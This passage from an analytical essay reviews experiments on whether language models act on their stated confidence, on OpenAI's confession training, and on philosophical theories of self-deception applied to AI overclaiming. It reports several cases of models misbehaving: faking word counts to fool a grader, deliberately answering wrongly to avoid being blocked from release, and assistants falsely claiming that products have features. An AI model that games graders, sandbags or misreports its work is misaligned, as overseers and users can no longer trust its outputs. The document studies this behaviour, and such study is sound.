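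They then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
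|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

GPT-5-nano clearly didn't act on its estimates. It put its chance of being right at about 50% on average, but kept answering when the penalties for wrong answers justified answering only if that chance was at least 91%. Qwen3-Next-Think's estimates were too high, often high enough to justify answering even at these penalties, and half of its decisions didn't fit them.

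Applying the threshold improved all ten models' scores. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' confidence contains useful information that they fail to use, but most of the gain could have come from answering fewer questions. Every score in the last column is still below 0, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Even a model that stated 50% for every question, and so had no idea which answers were wrong, would have scored exactly 0 with the threshold applied. The results show that the models didn't act on the doubts they expressed, but not that those doubts were about the right questions.

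### A reward for "I don't know"

Researchers can make admissions more attractive instead of penalizing errors more heavily. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They told it how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Whenever the model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether abstaining had prevented an error.

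If the reward for abstaining is *g* and the penalty for a wrong answer is *L*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (*g* + *L*) ÷ (1 + *L*). The table compares this threshold with the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold, no penalty | Answered, no penalty | Threshold, penalty of 1 | Answered, penalty of 1 |
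|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 0% | 87.8% | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 90% | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward for "I don't know" clearly reduced the share of questions answered, but the size of the reward mattered much less. With a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.2 reduced the share by 16 points. Raising the reward to 0.8 reduced it by only 4 more points, although the threshold rose from 60% to 90%. GPT-5 mini also answered more questions when the threshold was 50% and no reward was mentioned (84.8%) than when the threshold was 20% and a small reward was mentioned (76.7%). A model that compared its confidence with the threshold would have done the opposite. The reward seems to have acted mainly as a hint that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply.

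Even so, the additional admissions were mostly warranted. With a penalty of 1, adding a reward of 0.4 raised the share of errors that the model withheld from 25% to 48%, but the share of right answers withheld rose only from 4% to 10%. Random abstention would have withheld both at the same rate. Nobody had retrained GPT-5 mini, so it must already have had some information about which answers were doubtful and not used all of it under the original prompt. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a model will admit more of what it can already detect when it loses less by admitting it.

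Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 left the share of errors withheld almost unchanged, at 47%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, abstaining was always the better choice, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the right answers it had. This may be because the instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, so a model that knew the answer could earn the 40 points only by making a false statement. Answering despite the reward for abstaining could then be a form of honesty. A neutral reply such as "pass" would have avoided this problem.

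Prompt changes unrelated to payoffs had at least as much effect as the payoffs. Adding five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, lowered the share of questions the model answered from 68.9% to 56.4%. When the researchers kept the principles and payoffs but stopped asking for a confidence figure, the share fell to 25%. The model then withheld many more right answers, so it had become more cautious but no better at choosing what to withhold.

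Zong and colleagues also compared their full prompt with a simpler method, which ranked a model's answers by stated confidence and kept as many of the top answers as the model had given under the full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, 35.5% of the answers given were wrong with the full prompt and 32.3% with the ranking, so the prompt's payoffs and principles were no improvement on using stated confidence alone. They did help a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, whose answers were wrong 51.5% of the time with the full prompt and 57.1% with the ranking.

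### Separating the wording from the threshold

Models may therefore abstain more because of a word or phrase in the prompt. Moon tested for this in the November 2026 study of stated scoring rules, using 12 versions of four small open models, taken from successive stages of their training. The models answered short factual questions under a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which the prompt states a threshold and an abstention earns that fraction of a point.

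With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 5.5 points without this line and by 0.8 points with it.

Different wordings of the 75% rule gave abstention rates between 10% and 35%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without giving a threshold, gave a rate of 55%. Someone who tested only one of these prompts could have concluded that the models were reckless or that they were cautious, depending on the prompt.

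Many individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Across five thresholds, the models broke this rule at least once on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40%. A model's estimate of its chance of being right can't produce such reversals if it is wrong but stays the same across thresholds.

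The flat abstention rate of about 91% is harder to interpret. A model that thought nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right would be correct to abstain at every threshold. But the models had reason to be less pessimistic. Moon asked them whether each of their answers was true, adjusted their responses to match how often such answers were right, and used a program to apply the threshold. At 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models answered only 7% when they had the "I abstain" line. But the adjustment used the correct answers to questions from the same test. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on a set about more obscure facts, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

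Another of Moon's experiments removed the need for self-knowledge. The prompt gave a model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Lack of a probability cannot explain this failure, though some models gave their own opinion of the answer as much weight as the probability in the prompt. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question and answer, so seeing a tempting answer may cause some of the difficulty.

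Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when given a probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. They could partly apply the rule to a given probability, but hardly applied it when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

### Why the results differ

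The results of the contract experiment and RiskEval could both be true of the same model, even though they appear to conflict. Suppose a model accepts any task when its estimated chance of success is above 80%, whatever the stakes. A researcher who keeps the stake at $1 will find that the model's decisions follow its confidence and call it rational. If another researcher raises the penalty from 1 to 100, the model's decisions won't change, and it will look indifferent to risk. Barkan and colleagues could test this by offering the same contracts with penalties of $1, $3 and $9. If the models weigh their chances of success against the stakes, the minimum confidence at which they accept a contract should rise with the penalty.

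A constant cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-nano kept answering at an average confidence of 51%, while the models in the contract experiment often declined at higher confidence. The form of the request probably matters too. Barkan and colleagues asked for a yes or no before any work began, and reminded the models to learn from past failures. An exam question calls for an answer, and models get a great deal of practice at giving one during training. Moon cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues that supports this explanation. In that work, models made better choices when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

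Kumaran and colleagues, who found that abstention did rise with a stated threshold, also split the task into steps. They told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if that confidence was above the threshold. In RiskEval, by contrast, a model had to calculate that a penalty of 10 meant it should answer only if it was at least 91% confident. But a clear threshold isn't enough by itself, since Moon's models had one and mostly didn't follow it.

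Those models were small, which may be part of the reason. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on four leading models, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always abstained. So a model may need both an explicit rule and enough ability to apply it. That would also explain why some fairly capable models did badly in RiskEval, where the rule was implicit. But this is a guess, because no study has tested the same models on the same questions with both explicit and implicit rules.

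Zong and colleagues also made abstaining unusually easy, because GPT-5 mini could say "I don't know" and still give its best guess in the same reply. Even a model with a strong tendency to answer could therefore abstain without withholding an answer. This may be one reason why its abstentions increased, whereas those of the models in RiskEval did not.

### A stated penalty is an instruction

A more basic limit of all these experiments is that the penalties have no consequences for the model. A patient who chose the wrong task in the prize experiments went without the candy, whereas the 100 points a model "loses" exist only in the prompt, and nobody adjusts the model afterwards. A sentence about penalties can affect the model only as other instructions do, through what it learned in training about how to respond to such text.

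A model might therefore ignore a penalty because it is bad at following this kind of instruction, as Moon's models were even when they were given the probability. It might have a habit of answering, learned in training, that one sentence doesn't override. Or it might not detect that it is likely to be wrong. This last explanation is plausible for a model that reports being 94% sure, but poor for one that reports 51% and answers anyway. Even a model that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones could abstain from all of them when the penalty is 100.

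Researchers could test whether a stated penalty can reveal concealed knowledge by trying it on a model they know is concealing some. They could take a model that correctly says "I don't know" to certain questions and train it to answer them confidently instead. They would then check its internal activity to make sure it still distinguished those questions from the ones it could answer. If a stated penalty of 100 didn't bring back the admissions, researchers could infer little about what an ordinary model knows from its failure to respond to a penalty. This is like asking patients who know they are paralysed to pretend that they aren't.

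To give a model an incentive in the full sense, researchers would have to change its rewards in training, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, but then it is harder to tell what the model knew at the start.

### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI has tried removing the penalty for admission in training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The report does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

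OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases where it behaved well, the share of violations it concealed or missed is higher. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, that share would be 22%.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the reward for honesty should be harder to cheat than the reward for the task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, faking earns more reward on average than trying to solve it. Suppose the model could also fool the confession grader half the time by denying the fake. Admitting it would still earn more if the grader accepted the admission more than half the time.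 The admission should be easy to support, because the model can point to the trick it used.

An experiment with a weak grader fits this argument. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the grader by printing false word counts after its sentences. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. It also remained accurate about texts that met the requirement, so it hadn't simply learned to confess every time.

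Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training on a range of tests. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a failure outright, where before it had often said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its reports changed little. We would expect this pattern if the model had been holding back information. The result went the other way in one test, where the model deliberately gave wrong answers because a score above 50% would have prevented its release. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason.

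According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, not penalizing admissions removed most of the unwillingness to report and left mainly the errors that the model couldn't detect. But the researchers classified individual cases by their own judgement. The grader also had no record of what had happened, so the training rewarded convincing accounts, which may not always have been true.

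Writing a confession also lets the model recheck its work and perhaps find mistakes it missed while answering. This can't fully explain one published example, because the model had noted the possible error before it answered. Asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, it wrote in its private reasoning that it would approximate the counts and might not be exact. It then labelled the sentences in its answer as if the counts were right, and admitted only in the confession that they weren't.

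For other cases, researchers could test for privileged access by having a different model write the report from the same instructions and answers. Barak and colleagues are interested in comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work, which would be a similar test, but they have not yet done so.

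## Can a trained tendency to overclaim be called motivated?

OpenAI's model admitted more of its failures after the company rewarded it for honesty in a separate report. If a person changed this way, we would suspect they had previously had a motive to keep quiet. For a model, "motive" could mean that it pursues an aim while it answers, or only that past rewards left it with a tendency to answer in a certain way. Philosophers disagree about how much of a motive a person needs to count as self-deceived, and their disagreement bears on both patients and models.

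### Deceiving oneself on purpose

In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) describes a woman whose business shows signs of failing. She maintains that things are picking up and even takes out a loan. She has information that should lead her to the right belief, but a motive leads her to the opposite one.

On the traditional view, someone who deceives herself about her failing business does what a swindler does to a customer, by intentionally getting herself to believe something she knows is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two puzzles this raises. She would have to believe both that the business is failing and that it isn't, and she would have to fall for a trick she knows she is playing. Some philosophers reply that one part of the mind can hide things from another. Others spread the deception over time, as when an official forges her diary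 to cover up a crime, forgets the forgery, and believes the diary a year later. But deception that takes time can't explain a patient who claims to have moved an arm seconds after failing to move it.

In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that people can deceive themselves without intending to and without holding two contradictory beliefs. They need only acquire a false belief in a suitably biased way. Porcher (2015), in *Can Anosognosia Vindicate Traditionalism about Self-Deception?*, quotes Mele's earlier and more detailed conditions: the belief is false, a motive biases how the person treats the evidence, this bias produces the belief, and the person's evidence favours the opposite conclusion. The business owner would meet these conditions if her desire to succeed made her pay more attention to good months than to bad ones.

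Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a position in between. On this view, people deceive themselves through things they do intentionally, but they don't do them in order to be deceived. DT, the stroke patient who tried to avoid further video sessions, could fit this description if he wanted only to escape an upsetting experience.

A desire doesn't always bias belief, and Mele explains the difference by the cost of each possible mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers didn't produce it. If he wrongly gives it up, he loses a great pleasure, but if he wrongly trusts it, he loses little. A person who weighed these costs exactly would go on trusting the chocolate as long as:

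chance that it is ethical > cost of wrongly trusting it ÷ (cost of wrongly trusting it + cost of wrongly giving it up)

If wrongly giving up the chocolate is nine times as bad for Josh as wrongly trusting it, he will trust it until the chance that it is ethical falls to 10%. Now suppose he works for a fair-trade campaign and would lose credibility by eating tainted chocolate. If that makes the two mistakes equally bad, he will trust the chocolate only when the chance is above 50%. His desire is the same, but with the new stakes it takes less evidence to overturn his belief. A model can use the same arithmetic to decide when to answer under a stated penalty, so researchers can look for sensitivity to present stakes in both people and models.

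### A present motive and a history of reward

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. People who believe their own exaggerations don't show the signs of lying and avoid the mental effort it takes. Others may also punish them less if they discover the falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. People are bad at detecting lies, and some data suggest that they trust strong self-deceivers less. Disregarding the truth could also persuade others just as well, without giving the speaker false beliefs.

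Even if the proposal is right, it explains why people have the tendency, not what someone who overrates himself wants at the time. Our ancestors' need for energy may explain why children like sugar, but a child who takes a biscuit isn't trying to survive a famine. Similarly, a man may overrate his driving while alone in his kitchen, with nobody to persuade. By contrast, the people who became more overconfident after learning that they could earn money by persuading others did have a motive at the time.

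Reward in training resembles evolutionary history in that it shaped behavior in the past. It made high-scoring answers more likely, but usually nobody is scoring a released model when it answers a user. The model could therefore overclaim because of past rewards without aiming at anything now. But training might also have produced a process that estimates what the user will like and chooses the answer accordingly. That would be a present motive in a limited sense, even if the model felt nothing. The aim would still count as a motive despite coming from training, since people don't choose their basic desires either.

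### Three readings of AI overclaiming

Overclaiming could be a defect in self-knowledge. The model would then have no good estimate of its own reliability to leave out of its confident report. Gemma 3 27B comes close to this, because even its internal activity only weakly predicted its errors. GPT-5 mini fits less well, because when "I don't know" earned points, it withheld a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

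Overclaiming could instead be a habit of speech that serves no present aim. The model might have a good estimate but would use confident wording regardless of the estimate or the listener. The models that answered about as often regardless of how high the stated penalty was behaved much like this.

Alternatively, the model could follow a policy of using an accurate self-estimate and misreporting it when a false report is rewarded. The private reasoning of OpenAI's model included a statement that its word counts might be wrong, but the model then labelled the sentences as if the counts were right. This is consistent with such a policy, but a habit of producing tidy labels would have had the same result.

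The policy reading requires a model to have something like a belief about itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer a way to test for beliefs. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and the models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

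Those beliefs were about patients, a party game and social science experiments, but researchers could use the same method to measure a model's belief about its own chance of completing a task. They could ask it for a percentage, offer it bets and let it hand the task to another model. If a single probability predicted all these choices, but the model still told users "I can do this" when that probability was low, its statement to users would conflict with the belief behind its other choices. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, so researchers would have to measure the belief in nearly the same setting as the claim.

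### The "polite liar"

DeVilling argues for something close to the habit reading, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. DeVilling thinks that preference training rewards answers for the impression they make and so produces "structural indifference" to truth, without any intention to deceive.

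The paper is right that a well-calibrated model can still mislead users by never expressing its doubts. But this doesn't show that the model is indifferent to the truth, since a model that tracked the truth and hid it would behave the same way. The name "polite liar" suggests a model that hides the truth, although the paper argues for indifference.

DeVilling also assumes too quickly that any system whose reward ignores truth is itself indifferent to truth. Poker rewards players for winning chips, not for betting honestly, yet a good player keeps close track of the cards he holds. Similarly, a reward for impressing raters could teach a model to track its errors carefully and admit only those that raters would notice. The premise that the reward ignores truth is also too strong, because raters tend to prefer a correct answer when they can recognise one, and automatic checkers reward correct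 answers directly.

In one of the paper's examples, a model gave the current time in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to live data. The apology may show that the model could recognise its ignorance, or only that it gives in to any objection. To find out which, researchers would have to challenge its correct answers too and see whether it withdrew them just as readily.

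The paper has no new data, but *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar claim with small Llama models acting as shopping assistants. The researchers told the assistant that a product had the feature a shopper wanted, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature. They compared a model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

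| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also used a multiple-choice question to measure the probability the models gave to each claim. After training, the models' claims followed these probabilities less closely. They conclude that the models had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This is good evidence against explaining the overclaiming as a simple defect, at least in these older models.

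The result is weaker evidence of indifference. The researchers' index of indifference is 1 minus the size of the correlation between a model's claims and its internal probabilities, and they interpret a strong negative correlation as lying. But a salesman who lies only when the truth would lose him a sale would say "yes" almost every time he was asked whether a product had a feature, truthfully when it did and falsely when it didn't. His claims would have almost no correlation with his beliefs, so he would score as indifferent on the index even though he lies deliberately. The trained model also wasn't fully indifferent, since it claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't.

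### Noticing a fault and not minding

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) compares models to Babinski's indifferent patients, who knew they were paralysed but seemed unconcerned. Ten models reviewed long documents with contradictions between distant sections. One contract, for example, sent all disputes to arbitration in one clause and disputes about termination to a Tokyo court in another. When a single agent read the whole document, nine of the ten models found most of the contradictions. When five agents each reviewed one part and their reviews were combined into a report, the models missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions.

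Most of these misses happened because the document was divided and no agent was assigned to compare the sections. Fukui bases the comparison with patients on a few runs, including one with Claude Opus 4.7. Asked for private notes during the task, one agent wrote that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". The final report included praise for the contract's craft and concern about whether the team had been fair to an absent colleague, but it mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui calls this anosodiaphoria because the model seemed to register the fault without giving it any weight. He does not claim that the model has feelings or that the term identifies a mechanism.

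The comparison gives the private notes too much weight. A contract can favour one party in every clause without contradicting itself, so an agent could notice the unfairness and still miss that two clauses can't both apply. The fault was also in a contract, whereas Babinski's patients were indifferent to their own disability. We also don't know how common the behaviour is. When Fukui had an AI judge look for reports that gave false reassurance, only 17% to 50% of the reports it flagged were real cases, depending on the wording of the instructions.

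A closer counterpart would be a model that wrote a program, privately recorded that the program had failed its tests, and then reported that the work was done. Researchers could ask it directly whether the tests had passed. The comparison would hold if the model admitted the failure at once, as an indifferent patient admits a paralysis, but not if it denied the failure.

### Does denial need someone who feels threatened?

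One objection to calling a model's overclaiming "denial" is that denial protects someone from a threat they feel. The philosopher Neil Levy requires such a threat before he counts a patient with anosognosia as self-deceived. As Porcher reports Levy's conditions, the patient must believe that the limb is healthy, also believe or strongly suspect that it is impaired, and form the first belief because the second is profoundly disturbing. None of the experiments on overclaiming shows that a model is disturbed by anything.

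A defender of the comparison can reply that the explanation needs only a bias towards rewarded reports. Some theories of human self-deception don't require the false belief to be comforting either. A jealous husband may convince himself on little evidence that his wife is unfaithful, even though he badly wants her to be faithful. On Mele's account, he may do this because he thinks it worse to be fooled than to be wrongly suspicious.

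The reply succeeds, but it makes the explanation much less like denial. Suppose a grocer adjusts a scale to read heavy. The grocer's profit explains the false readings, but the scale has no motive. If a model's overclaiming is a habit, the rewards used in training explain it in the same way. To call the model itself motivated, we need evidence that something in it responds to what a false claim would gain now.

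*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) may offer a closer parallel to the biased reasoning that Mele describes. After training on user feedback, models wrote reasoning that justified the behaviour training had rewarded, even when this meant misreading the situation. The researchers called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning) but left its mechanism open. Researchers could test whether the misreading produced the behaviour by replacing it with a correct reading and letting the model continue. If the behaviour stayed the same, the written reasoning was probably only a justification for it.

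### Evidence that would separate the readings

A false statement that happens to be useful doesn't establish a policy. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces a plan to trade and conceal the trade, although nothing in it favours concealment.

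Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false statements, a denial of a trade that happened and an admission of one that didn't. Only the denial protects a profit, so a model that favors only false denials may be responding to the benefit. This comparison isn't enough for overclaiming, because a habit of reporting success also produces errors in only one direction. To distinguish motive from habit, researchers would have to change what the listener knows or wants.

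| Test | Defect in self-knowledge | Habit of speech | Policy of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers look for the model's errors in its internal activity | Little or no signal | Perhaps a clear signal | A clear signal |
| The listener can easily check the claim | Little change | Little change | Fewer false claims |
| A modest answer pays better than a confident one | No selective change | Little change | False modesty about tasks the model can do |

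In the shopping experiment, for example, researchers could give some shoppers the product's specifications and tell the assistant so. The assistant would then gain nothing by making a false claim to them. In Shkolnikov's own experiments with two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the proposed mechanism, but in other tests the recipient's knowledge affected the models' preference for a false answer.

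There is also some evidence that a model can pretend to be less capable than it is. In the OpenAI test, a model failed on purpose so that it would still be released. A habit of sounding capable can't explain this, although the test itself gave the model a reason to fail.

A complicated habit can still look like a policy in these tests. Training might teach a model to be careful whenever a user mentions having a document, without the model estimating whether a false claim would succeed. Researchers should therefore use situations that differ from training and require the model to work out whether the listener could catch the error. They could also alter the model's internal confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If the model is following a policy, lowering its confidence should make it admit doubt more often to a listener who can check, but conceal doubt more often from one who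 can't.
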